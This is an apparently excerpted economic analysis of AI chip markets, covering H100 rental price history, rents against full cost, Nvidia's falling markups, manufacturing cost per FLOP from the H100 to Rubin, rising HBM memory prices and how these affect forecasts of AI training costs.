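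Something like this seems to have happened in early 2026. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) argue that Nvidia and TSMC were charging much less than buyers would have paid, which left the profits to AI developers, cloud companies and memory makers. They expected a data centre's equipment to cost $38.1 per watt with Vera Rubin, up only slightly from $37.4 with the GB300, although performance per watt would more than double. They call TSMC's failure to raise prices a strategic error.

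### Three years of H100 rents

Customers have been renting the H100 since 2023, so its rental price is a good record of how the market has moved. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* comes with a price history. The composite index combines cloud and marketplace prices with contract surveys, and gives the largest clouds the most weight. The contract column shows the price range of the middle half of one-year deals.

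| Period | Composite index | One-year contracts | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

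The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract fell by 44%, from $3.05 to $1.70. The reported fall of 79% starts instead from a peak of $8, which was probably an early list price for renting by the hour. The $8 comes from *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), which dates the peak to late 2024. That date is hard to believe, because the composite index was already below $4 by then, and another index that Crosley cites stood at $3.06 in September 2024.

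Much of that fall would have happened even without more competition, because newer chips offer more performance per dollar. That measure has been improving by about 49% a year, which would have cut the value of an H100 by roughly 60% to 65% over the same two and a half years or so. The rent fell by less than that, so the H100 was still holding its value unusually well when rents were lowest.

Cloud companies competed fiercely, and Crosley counts more than 300 new providers. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), before late 2025 operators cared more about keeping their chips busy than about the price they got, because they expected the next generation of chips to push rents down further. SemiAnalysis had described GPU rental as a buyers' market.

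Dylan Patel argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that if Nvidia could make as many new chips as customers wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would be worth about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, because nobody would pay more for an old chip than the same work costs on a new one.

Rents in early 2026 were far above that. A GB200 does about 2.5 times as many dense 16-bit operations per second as an H100 and costs a large owner $1.86 an hour, so at equal utilisation it does the work of one H100 for about $0.74 an hour. Customers who paid $2.35 an hour for an H100 in March 2026 presumably couldn't get enough GB200s at close to cost. SemiAnalysis reports that half of the providers it asked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier.

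The composite index hardly moved during this shortage, going from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while the price of one-year contracts rose by 38%. Companies that rent out chips by the hour seldom change their prices, so when demand rises they run out of chips before they raise the price. By February they had sold out. Posted prices can therefore make computing look cheap when nobody can get it at that price.

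Later figures come from different indexes, so they can't safely be combined into one series. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that the H100's price rose 63% in a single month in the spring of 2026, based on data from Ornn, which tracks computing prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed rentals from smaller cloud companies averaged $2.74 an hour, up 4.6% in 30 days, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The $2.74 is probably closer to what customers pay, because it covers actual deals and gives more weight to the large ones.

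The market then seems to have turned again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in the weeks before the end of November. In *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, also from The Information, brokers say that some AI start-ups are quietly trying to pass on servers they have rented. Even so, GPU rents were still up over the year as a whole, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026).

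### Have rents fallen below cost?

An owner who has already paid for a chip gains by renting it out at any price above its running cost. Owners of accelerators are under particular pressure to accept low offers because, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, computing cannot be stored. The income lost while a chip sits idle cannot be recovered, whereas a memory maker can store unsold chips and sell them later.

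Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour in total when a company deploys many of them and uses them for five years. The midpoint price for one-year contracts in October 2025 was 21% higher. The cheapest quarter of contracts were priced at $1.45 or less, so some owners were probably renting them out below full cost. If an H100 costs about as much to run and house as an H200, which is $0.35 an hour, even $1.45 is about four times that.

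This result is sensitive to the assumed life of the chip. If the chip lasted four years instead of five, with a 10% cost of capital, the full cost would be about $1.60 an hour. Between a quarter and half of the one-year contracts signed when prices were lowest would then have been priced below full cost.

A chip can still be a good investment if one contract is below full cost, because that contract brings in only part of what the chip earns. At the midpoint prices, an owner who put an H100 into service in mid-2023 and signed a new one-year contract every summer would have charged $2.98 an hour in the first year, $2.30 in the second and $1.85 in the third, for a total of about $62,000. Patel's $1.40 an hour comes to about $61,000 over five years. Even if chips cost more in 2023, this owner had recovered most or all of the investment by mid-2026 and still had a working chip. An owner who started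 in late 2025 on a contract at $1.45 was relying on rents to rise, which they did.

The price of a new accelerator is much more sensitive to rents than these figures suggest. The rest of the system around a GB300, including its building and electricity, costs about $1.35 an hour, and only the rent above that can pay for the accelerator. With the accelerator's annual charge at 24% of its purchase price, the most a buyer can afford to pay for it is

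maximum price = (expected rent − $1.35) × 8,760 / 0.24

| Rent expected over the chip's life | Most a buyer would pay for the accelerator |
| --- | --- |
| $2.31 an hour | $35,000 |
| $2.00 | $23,700 |
| $1.61 | $9,500, about what it costs to make |
| $1.50 | $5,500 |
| $1.35 | nothing |

A 13% fall in the expected rent, from $2.31 to $2.00, reduces what a buyer can pay for the accelerator by a third. A 30% fall, to $1.61, reduces it to the manufacturing cost. Below that rent, Nvidia would lose money on any new GB300 it ordered, though chips already in a data centre would keep running at much lower rents.

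Nvidia is a long way from selling accelerators at a loss, but memory makers sold chips at a loss in the 2023 downturn. Micron reported revenue of $15.5 billion for that fiscal year and a cost of goods sold of $17.0 billion. Part of that cost was a write-down of unsold stock, and much of the rest was depreciation on factories Micron had already paid for. Its operations still brought in $1.6 billion more cash than they used. Closing the factories would have left Micron worse off, so it kept most of them running and cut production.

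### Why a glut ends

Prices below full cost discourage the investment that would keep them low. Micron cut its spending on plant and equipment that year by about a third, to under $8 billion. Three years later, memory was in short supply and the company's gross margin was 87%. The cuts contributed to the shortage, but demand from AI data centres also grew much faster than memory makers had expected.

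Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the rental market early in 2026. H100 rents had just reached their low, and the cost of memory for servers was rising fast. Server makers raised their prices by much more than their own costs had risen, according to SemiAnalysis. At those prices, some cloud companies could no longer expect a good return on new servers, so they delayed or dropped their plans. Capacity that would have kept rents down never arrived, while demand kept growing.

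How long a glut of accelerators would last depends mostly on demand. In the small market above, 5 million chips earn a rent of $1 each. If nobody orders more and every use becomes worth $1 more within a year, the rent returns to $2 in that time. If demand doesn't change, the rent returns to $2 only after a million chips wear out. That could take several years, because most accelerators in service are young. Nvidia's sales doubled in the year to October 2026, so a large part of the world's stock is less than two years old.

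Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keeps older Nvidia chips worth renting. The cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Customers who run these models themselves care about the cost per task and can do without the newest hardware. Their demand slows the fall in rents during a glut, but it also prolongs the surplus because owners retire fewer old chips.

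### The case for lower margins

Slower growth in spending is the most immediate threat to high prices. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business payments company Ramp, told Phillips that firms can now do a lot of work with fairly cheap models. Spending growth is slowing fastest at the firms that use AI most. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to open models and to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

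Usage has kept rising as tokens have become cheaper, but chip rents depend on how much customers spend per chip. If spending on AI rises 50% in a year while the number of chips doubles, spending per chip falls 25%, however many more tokens the chips produce. Investors' money can make up the shortfall for a while, since AI developers also rent chips with the capital they raise.

Rents at the top of the market have already fallen. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX recently cut its rents for Blackwell chips by close to 30%. Parekh adds that Anthropic has handed chips back and that restrictions on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres may free up more. SpaceX could still cut its rents much further before they reached cost. It had been able to charge $25 million to $40 million per megawatt per year, so a 30% cut would leave $17.5 million to $28 million, against a full cost of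 about $10 million for GB300s.

Rival chips threaten Nvidia's own margin more directly. EconoTimes reports that the investment bank Evercore ISI expects Google to sell $75 billion of TPUs to outside customers in 2027 and $113 billion in 2028. The 2028 figure is about a quarter of Nvidia's annual revenue at its October 2026 rate. OpenAI is also in talks to install its own chip, Jalapeño, in a data centre, according to The Information.

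The five cloud companies that provide most of Nvidia's revenue ought to have some power over its prices. So far they have used it mainly to get cheaper networking equipment. Nishball and colleagues surveyed cloud companies and found that small ones could pay twice as much as the largest for the same Nvidia switch, partly because the largest have engineers who can build a network without Nvidia's ready-made package. But Nvidia charged large and small customers similar prices for accelerators, which suggests that the biggest buyers cannot force those prices down.

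New factories would lower prices the most, because they would let all chipmakers expand at once. TSMC has already raised the upper limit of its investment budget for 2026. SemiAnalysis complained in the spring that stock-market investors still expected an eventual oversupply despite the shortage, but the surplus of servers in November makes that expectation seem more plausible.

### The case against

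Nishball and colleagues argued the opposite in May. They expected demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which makes the newest accelerators, to exceed its full capacity in the second half of 2026. Memory factories were already running at over 90% of capacity, and the researchers saw no meaningful relief coming. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. Dylan Patel expects the supply of ASML's lithography machines to be the main limit on AI computing by 2030, which would slow expansion at every foundry.

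These limits weaken the argument that rival chips will push prices down. TPUs and Trainium chips use the same kinds of memory, packaging and wafers as Nvidia's accelerators. If Google gets more HBM, other buyers get less, unless memory makers produce more. Competition from Google can therefore reduce the part of Nvidia's margin that comes from having the best chip, but it can't end a shortage of parts. During a shortage, the profit Nvidia gave up could go to the memory makers.

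Software also slows the move to Nvidia's rivals. Nishball and colleagues consider Nvidia clearly ahead in software, in the range of tools other companies have built for its chips, and in how reliably customers can get its systems working. This lead matters less to the largest buyers, which can write their own low-level code, than to the thousands of smaller customers who rent from cloud companies and so influence which chips those companies buy.

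SemiAnalysis' strongest claim is that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before demand falls. Nishball and colleagues support this with the company's own spending on tokens, which equals about 30% of what it pays its employees, and say it would happily pay more for the best models. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $44 billion in about four months.

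One research firm full of AI enthusiasts is weak evidence about businesses in general, and SemiAnalysis also has a stake in this market because it sells pricing data and helps arrange rentals. The average return also matters less than the return on the last dollar spent. A firm can earn ten times what it pays for its first million tokens and very little on its hundredth million. Kharazian observes that the heaviest users are cutting back fastest, which suggests that some have reached that point or have found cheaper models for less demanding work.

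Whether better software raises chip rents depends on how much more customers spend when tokens get cheaper. Nishball and colleagues found that three software improvements raised a B300's output on one model from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens a second, which is like having 14 times as many chips for this kind of work. If customers respond by spending more in total, each chip earns more and rents rise. If they spend about the same, sellers have more output but are competing for the same money. Total spending rose in early 2026, but it now seems to be levelling off.

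The two cases are mostly about different margins, and some can shrink while others stay high. Cloud companies' margins would shrink first. Patel's typical contract price of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt works out to about $2.20 to $3.30 an hour for a GB300, which costs its owner $2.31 an hour. Rents at the upper end could therefore fall by 30% before the chip stopped being worth buying at Nvidia's current price. Nvidia wouldn't have to cut that price to keep selling as many chips until rents had fallen that far. Memory makers' margins would probably last longest, because memory factories take years to build and the largest customers have signed long contracts. A rapid fall in rents is therefore quite possible in 2027, but accelerator prices would get close to manufacturing cost only if demand collapsed or after several years of new factories.

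### If AI could do a skilled worker's job

Dwarkesh Patel argued in the same interview with Dylan Patel that all of this could change if AI became good enough to replace skilled workers. Some researchers estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. A knowledge worker can produce more than $100,000 of value a year, so an H100 that could do the same work would pay for itself within a couple of months.

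At $100,000 a year, the chip would earn $11.40 an hour, eight times its full cost, and would recover a purchase price of $26,000 in about three months. If it matched a person's output per hour and worked all 8,760 hours of the year instead of 2,000, it would produce $438,000 of work a year and recover its price in three weeks. Employers would compete for such chips and bid their rent up towards the value of the work, far above the cost of making them.

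Dwarkesh Patel admits that the brain estimate is very uncertain, and an H100 probably has far less memory than a brain. But the argument holds even if the estimate is far off. If it took five H100s to replace one person, each would still bring in about $10 an hour, around the clock.

A mild form of this has already happened. Dylan Patel points out that GPT-5.4 is better and cheaper to run than GPT-4, so an H100 running it produces more tokens, and each token is worth more. He concludes that an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier. According to SemiAnalysis, some customers in March were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market. That is about eight times what such a chip costs a large owner per hour.

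The usual reply is that each additional chip would be worth less. The first million AI workers would fill the most valuable unfilled jobs, and the hundred-millionth would do much less valuable work. Much work also depends on things that would not increase along with the chips, such as laboratories and customers. The value of the last chip added sets the rent for all of them, so rents would fall as the number of chips grew.

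How fast it would fall is less obvious. Countries with more skilled workers don't generally pay them less, because skilled people start companies and create work for one another. Capable AI systems might do that too. The table shows how much difference this would make, assuming the rent starts at $11.40, the number of chips doubles every year and demand doesn't otherwise change.

| If the rent falls by 1%, users want | Growth in chips needed to bring the rent down to $1.40 | Time needed |
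| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% more chips | 2.9 times | 1.5 years |
| 1% more chips | 8 times | 3 years |
| 2% more chips | 66 times | 6 years |

If growth is slower than doubling, which the memory shortage makes fairly likely, the high rents would last longer. Better chips and more efficient models would bring rents down sooner, because they have the same effect as adding chips.

In the extreme case, where extra AI workers stayed almost as valuable as the first, the price of chips might never fall to today's manufacturing cost. Chipmakers would keep expanding while it was profitable, bidding up the price of electricity, lithography machines and engineers until making another chip cost as much as it sold for.

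Part of the disagreement is about what to measure the price against. If capable AI made the economy many times larger, a chip's rent could rise in dollars and still shrink as a share of economic output. An AI developer deciding whether it can afford a training run would compare the rent with its own revenue, which would presumably be growing as well.

Many developers would not pay the higher rents immediately. CoreWeave has rented out over 98% of its computing on contracts of more than three years, so it couldn't raise the price of those chips if their value jumped. AI developers that had signed early would keep the gain until their contracts ran out. A competitor that needed more chips in the meantime would pay as much as the last available chip could earn.

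## Is the manufacturing cost per FLOP itself falling?

Computing can get cheaper even if chipmakers keep their markups, as long as each new chip does more arithmetic per dollar of manufacturing cost. Price-performance is the computing performance a buyer gets per dollar of price. Cost-performance is the performance per dollar of manufacturing cost. Because the markup is price divided by cost,

price-performance = cost-performance / markup

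Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make and sells for $30,000. If the maker halves the price to $15,000, price-performance doubles without any technical progress. The maker could halve the price again, to $7,500, but a third halving would take it below cost. Gains from better designs have no such limit, so it matters whether buyers' gains have come from better designs or from lower margins.

### Price-performance since 2023

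Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of all AI chips sold grew by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. The estimate is adjusted for inflation; without the adjustment, growth was 45% a year.

Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Export rules lowered the early figures slightly, because the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, made up about a tenth of spending in mid-2024 and offered less than a third of an H100's performance per dollar. With one big jump in 12 quarters of data, the growth rate depends on how it is calculated. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%.

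Some of this growth came from existing chips getting cheaper. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, its performance per dollar rose by a quarter.

Scoring the GB300 on 16-bit instead of 4-bit arithmetic lowers the growth between the first and last quarters from about 40% a year to 30%.

### What does an H100 cost to make?

The best-known estimate of the H100's manufacturing cost is $3,320, from the financial firm Raymond James. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* reports that this covers the chip and the other components on its board, but that it is unclear how deep the analysis went. If the figure is right, the B200, which costs $6,400 to make, provides 18% more 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar of manufacturing cost than the H100.

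Even that gain disappears under a more recent estimate. Epoch AI puts the cost of parts for an H200 at $3,480. The H200's extra 61 gigabytes of memory account for about $1,000 of that, so the parts for an H100 should cost about $2,500.

Nvidia's accounts provide a check. The H20 inventory it wrote off in 2025 cost $1.9 billion to manufacture. Independent reports put the number of chips at 600,000 to 700,000, so each cost $2,700 to $3,200 to make. An H20 has 16 gigabytes more memory than an H100, worth about $240, which implies that an H100 costs $2,500 to $2,900 to make.

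The parts also add up to about $2,500. The H100 column below assumes the same die yield and memory price as for the B200, about 30 packages per packaging wafer, and $400 for the board and testing.

| Part | H100 | B200 | H100, per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | B200, per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor dies | $450 | $900 | $455 | $400 |
| High-bandwidth memory | $1,200 | $2,900 | $1,210 | $1,290 |
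| Packaging | $400 | $1,100 | $405 | $490 |
| Failed packages | $50 | $1,000 | $50 | $445 |
| Board, assembly, testing | $400 | $500 | $405 | $220 |
| Total | $2,500 | $6,400 | $2,525 | $2,845 |

On these figures, a B200 costs 13% more to make than an H100 per unit of dense 16-bit performance. The estimates are uncertain enough that the cost could instead have fallen, though not by a large amount. If the H100 costs $2,250 to $2,900 and the B200 $5,700 to $7,300, the change could be anything from a 14% fall to a 43% rise.

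Manufacturing cost per unit of memory bandwidth didn't fall either. The H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory and the B200 reads 8 trillion, but the cost per trillion bytes a second rose from about $750 to $800.

### Why Blackwell did not lower the cost

Chip designers have usually relied on new manufacturing processes to fit more transistors onto the same area of silicon, but Blackwell is an exception. SemiAnalysis explains that problems with TSMC's original 3-nanometre process left Nvidia on the 4-nanometre process it had used for the H100. Nvidia had to double the silicon to get more transistors, so the B200 has two large dies where the H100 has one.

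The silicon cost per FLOP still fell by 12%, and the cost per transistor fell by 23%. Each B200 die has 104 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion on the H100's die, and does 14% more 16-bit arithmetic.

Higher packaging costs more than cancelled this saving. TSMC needs a more complex method to join two dies. Epoch AI estimates that this method costs $17,000 per packaging wafer, compared with $12,000 for the older one. The packages are also larger, so fewer fit on each wafer. Failed packages, which are rare with the older method, added even more to the cost.

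Yields for the new method improved during 2025, so the $6,400 figure may already be too high for later B200s. At a packaging yield of 97%, a B200 would cost about $5,500 to make, which is 3% less per unit of 16-bit performance than the previous-generation H100.

### From the H100 to Rubin

The next table adds more chips and lists each chip's memory relative to its speed. The Rubin figures are rough and assume two dies with the same size and yield as the B200's, $1,450 for packaging, $500 for other parts, and an 80% packaging yield. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the latest generation of HBM.

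| Chip | Manufacturing cost | Dense 16-bit peak, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Cost per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Memory per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | $2,500 | 0.99 | $2,500 | 81 GB |
| H200 | $3,480 | 0.99 | $3,500 | 142 GB |
| B200 | $6,400 | 2.25 | $2,800 | 85 GB |
| B300 | $8,500 | 2.25 | $3,800 | 128 GB |
| TPU v7 | $5,050 | 2.3 | $2,200 | 83 GB |
| Rubin, memory at $16.60 per GB | $9,300 | 4.0 | $2,300 | 72 GB |
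| Rubin, memory at $53 per GB | $22,400 | 4.0 | $5,600 | 72 GB |

The H100 and B200 have similar amounts of memory relative to their speed, and the same is roughly true of the H200 and B300. In both pairs, the cost per FLOP rose slightly from the older chip to the newer one.

Rubin moves to 3 nanometres. Epoch AI's middle estimates are $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, $18,500 for 4 nanometres and $17,500 for 5 nanometres. The B200 estimate used $17,000, so Rubin's silicon costs about 18% more. It does 78% more 16-bit arithmetic, so the silicon cost per FLOP falls by about a third. But dies make up only about 14% of the B200's cost, so saving a third on them would lower the total by just 5%.

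The price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters far more. Each $10 increase in the price per gigabyte adds about $3,600 to the cost of a Rubin chip, including memory lost in failed packages. HBM must cost less than about $19 per gigabyte for Rubin to be cheaper to make per 16-bit FLOP than the H100 was.

All of these comparisons disadvantage newer chips, because Nvidia has put much of its effort into smaller number formats. IFP, a think tank, notes that Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) are substantially more powerful than Hopper chips (the H100's generation) in 4-bit arithmetic. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so its fastest format is 8-bit. If each chip uses its fastest format, the B200 does 78% more operations per second per dollar of manufacturing cost than the H100.

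The gain is smaller in practice. At the speeds measured in training on Blackwell chips, the chip cost of training is 10% to 32% lower on a B200 in 4-bit arithmetic than on an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. This assumes that the H100 gains as little from 8-bit arithmetic as the Blackwell chips did, and it doesn't account for any loss of accuracy.

### How much came from lower markups?

The price-performance of Nvidia's chips improved a lot even though their cost-performance barely changed, so the markup (the ratio of price to manufacturing cost) must have fallen. An H100 sold for $30,000 in 2023, twelve times its estimated manufacturing cost of $2,500. In the last quarter of 2025, the average markup on Nvidia's leading chips was about 5.3, with GB300s making up two-thirds of spending on those chips.

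By Epoch AI's measure, the average Nvidia chip in that quarter offered about 2.7 times the performance per dollar of an H100 in 2023. That increase breaks down as follows.

| Change | Effect on performance per dollar |
| --- | --- |
| Markup fell from 12 to 5.3 | × 2.26 |
| GB300's score counts 4-bit arithmetic | × 1.34 |
| Other prices in the economy rose | × 1.08 |
| 16-bit cost-performance fell | × 0.82 |
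| Total | × 2.7 |

The last effect comes mostly from the extra memory in the GB300, which a measure of arithmetic alone doesn't count.

The split depends heavily on the H100's cost. With the older $3,320 estimate, the markup starts at 9.0 instead of 12. The fall in markup is then still the largest factor, at 1.7, and cost-performance rises by about 9% instead of falling.

Prices at the time support this. In 2024 SemiAnalysis expected many people to be surprised by how low Nvidia priced the B200. Nvidia may have given up profit on each chip to keep customers from turning to rivals, or it may have charged unusually high prices for the H100 during the 2023 shortage. Either way, buyers can't expect many more gains of this kind, because halving a markup of 5.3 twice brings it close to 1.

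Over a longer period, the technology has improved a lot. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as a P100 did in 2016. Lower markups probably explain none of that gain, because Nvidia's company-wide gross margin has risen from just under 60% to about 75% since then. The gain comes from new processes, hardware built for matrix multiplication and smaller number formats. The weak result for the B200 covers only one change of generation, and Nvidia couldn't use a new process for it.

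### Google's chips did get cheaper to make

TPUs show that cost per FLOP could fall quickly over the same years. The prices below are what Google pays Broadcom for each chip. The first three are Epoch AI's estimates, and the TPU v7 price is the one from the earlier comparison. If Broadcom's margin has stayed about the same, these prices rise and fall with manufacturing cost.

| Chip | Google's cost | Dense 16-bit peak, 10¹² FLOP/s | FLOP/s per dollar, v5e = 1 | Memory |
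| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPU v5e (2023) | $2,700 | 197 | 1.0 | 16 GB |
| TPU v5p (2023) | $6,000 | 459 | 1.0 | 95 GB |
| TPU v6e (2024) | $4,100 | 918 | 3.1 | 32 GB |
| TPU v7 (2025) | $12,000 | 2,300 | 2.6 | 192 GB |

The v5e and the v7 have about the same amount of memory for their speed, so they are the fairest pair to compare. Google's cost per FLOP fell by 62% from the v5e to the v7, in about two years.

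Much of that improvement was Google catching up with Nvidia. If Broadcom's margin was 60%, the v5e cost about $1,080 to make and had less than half the H100's cost-performance. The v7's cost-performance is about 15% better than the H100's. Google may find the next improvement harder now that its chips are level with or ahead of Nvidia's.

### Memory's growing share

Memory's share of component spending at Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Over the same period, packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, and the share for boards and other parts fell from 15% to about 10%.

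Errors in the memory estimate alone could put the share anywhere from 48% to 56% at the first date and from 60% to 67% at the second. If the estimates for every other component were also wrong, in the opposite direction, the ranges would widen to 42%–62% and 54%–73% and would overlap. But an error in the assumed price of memory would probably shift both shares in the same direction, so the increase is more certain than either share.

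The increase in 2024 and 2025 came mainly from putting more memory in each chip. The four designers' spending on HBM rose from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025, while their spending on everything else rose from about $10 billion to $21 billion.

Suppliers could not keep up with demand. The four designers used about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024, and 97% by the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's share alone rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025. Export controls on sales to China had freed some supply at the end of 2024, but new American chips soon used it up. According to Epoch AI, major customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix and for ASML's lithography machines.

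### The price rise of 2026

Before the worst of the increase in input costs, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that these costs were rising and that the company was working to keep its gross margin in the mid-seventies (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025).

Ordinary memory, which Nvidia's racks also need, then became part of the problem too. HBM uses the same basic type of memory chip as phones and servers, so a factory that makes more HBM has less capacity for ordinary memory. When Nvidia reported results in August 2026, Kress said that building AI infrastructure had largely caused the shortage, and that the same demand was driving Nvidia's growth.

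Nvidia gave unusually detailed guidance with those results, according to Financial News' *NVIDIA Faces Memory Crunch as Margins Fall Even If Sales Rise 70%* (2026).

| Period | Gross margin |
| --- | --- |
| May to July 2026 | 75% |
| August to October 2026 | 74% expected; 74.8% reported |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | 71–72% expected |
| February 2027 to January 2028 | 72–73% expected |

In November Nvidia repeated its forecast of a 71% to 72% margin for the current quarter and expected revenue of about $130 billion, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). At that revenue, a margin of 71.5% instead of 75% means $4.6 billion more in costs. Memory may not account for all of the increase, because Nvidia is also increasing production of Vera Rubin, and new products often have higher costs at first.

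Nvidia is also raising prices. Financial News cites American reports that Nvidia told major customers to expect a 15% increase for Vera Rubin and other next-generation servers from the start of 2027. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in February.

Nvidia's percentage margin can fall without reducing its profit on each sale. Suppose the 15% increase applied to everything it sells and its margin settled at 72.5%.

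| For each $100 of sales at the old prices | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $100 | $115.00 |
| Nvidia's cost | $25 | $31.60 |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $75 | $83.40 |

Nvidia's cost would rise by $6.60 and the customer's bill by $15, so Nvidia's gross profit would grow by 11% on the same quantity of hardware. Nvidia would have to raise its price by 26% to keep its full 75% margin, so it is absorbing some of the cost pressure only in the sense that it could have charged more.

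The guidance is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's forecast that HBM will rise from $16.60 to about $53 per gigabyte. That increase would add about $750,000 to GF Securities' $2.1 million estimate for the parts in a Vera Rubin rack. If Nvidia raised the rack's price by 15% from Morgan Stanley's figure of $7.8 million, its margin would be 68%. To reach a 72.5% margin, it would have to raise the price by a third.

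A 15% price increase and a 72.5% margin are consistent with HBM costing about $34 per gigabyte, if no other rack costs rise. This rough calculation from three firms' estimates suggests that Nvidia expects to pay less than $53 per gigabyte, or that larger price increases are coming.

### A real cost or someone else's margin?

If HBM cost $34 per gigabyte, a Rubin chip would cost Nvidia about $15,500, and its manufacturing cost per 16-bit FLOP would be more than 50% higher than the H100's. Very little of that increase would pay for more labour, machines or materials. SK hynix earned an overall operating margin of 47% in the third quarter of 2025. If HBM had the same margin, a gigabyte that sold for $16.60 cost about $8.80 to produce, including research and overheads. At that production cost, the margin would be 74% at a price of $34 and 83% at $53.

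HBM4 is harder to make than the previous generation, so its production cost has probably risen somewhat. But that cost would have to double for a $34 price to leave the old margin, which seems unlikely given that Micron's total costs rose only 37% in the year to August 2026. Most of the price increase is profit for memory makers, and the customer pays for it along with Nvidia's own larger profit.

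In one sense the cost is still real, because while factories are full, memory used in an accelerator is unavailable to phone and laptop makers. The high price reflects what those makers would have paid for it. More accelerators therefore mean fewer or more expensive phones and laptops. Unlike the cost of silicon and labour, this cost disappears once memory makers have built enough factories.

The higher HBM price raises the floor on new chips, whatever its cause. If HBM returned to $16.60, the floor for a Rubin would fall from $15,500 to $9,300.

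Designers can also respond by using less memory. The TPU v6e has only 35 gigabytes per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than half as much as an H100, and costs about $1,900 per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to make. Programmers find the chip awkward to use, but as memory prices rise, it becomes worth tolerating more awkwardness to save memory.

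## How does the floor change forecasts of training costs?

Memory prices can push the cost of a new accelerator up for a year or two, but people who forecast AI training usually look further ahead than that. Most of their forecasts start from one identity:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

If a developer's training spending doubles every year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the two growth factors multiply, so its training compute grows by a factor of 2.8 a year.

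At 40% utilisation, a GB300 performs 3.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so at $2.31 an hour a dollar buys 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the whole rack sold at cost, an hour would cost $1.20 and a dollar would buy 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The table is for a developer who spends $1 billion every year while chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year.

| Year | FLOP, markup unchanged | FLOP, racks at cost from year 1 | Growth with racks at cost |
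| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | – |
| 1 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 5.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 7.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 times |

The lower markup nearly doubles growth in year 1 and doesn't affect it after that. The developer stays about two years ahead of where it would have been.

### How forecasters price computing

Cottier and colleagues estimated the training costs of 41 leading models released up to the end of 2023. A developer can use its chips again after a run, so they charged each run only for the value that the hardware lost during it. They assumed that hardware loses 28% of its value each year because newer chips offer more for the same money. For a single run, they approximated the loss as

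cost of a run ≈ value of the hardware × years of use × 0.32

A $30,000 chip used for 100 days of a training run therefore adds about $2,650 to the run's cost. With electricity included, GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million by this method, although the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The cost of leading runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

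Apart from electricity, these costs are proportional to the price of the hardware, so a lower markup would reduce all later costs by the same factor. The researchers' second method shows that such a shift has little effect on the trend. When they priced training at cloud rental rates, costs were about twice as high on average but grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 2.4.

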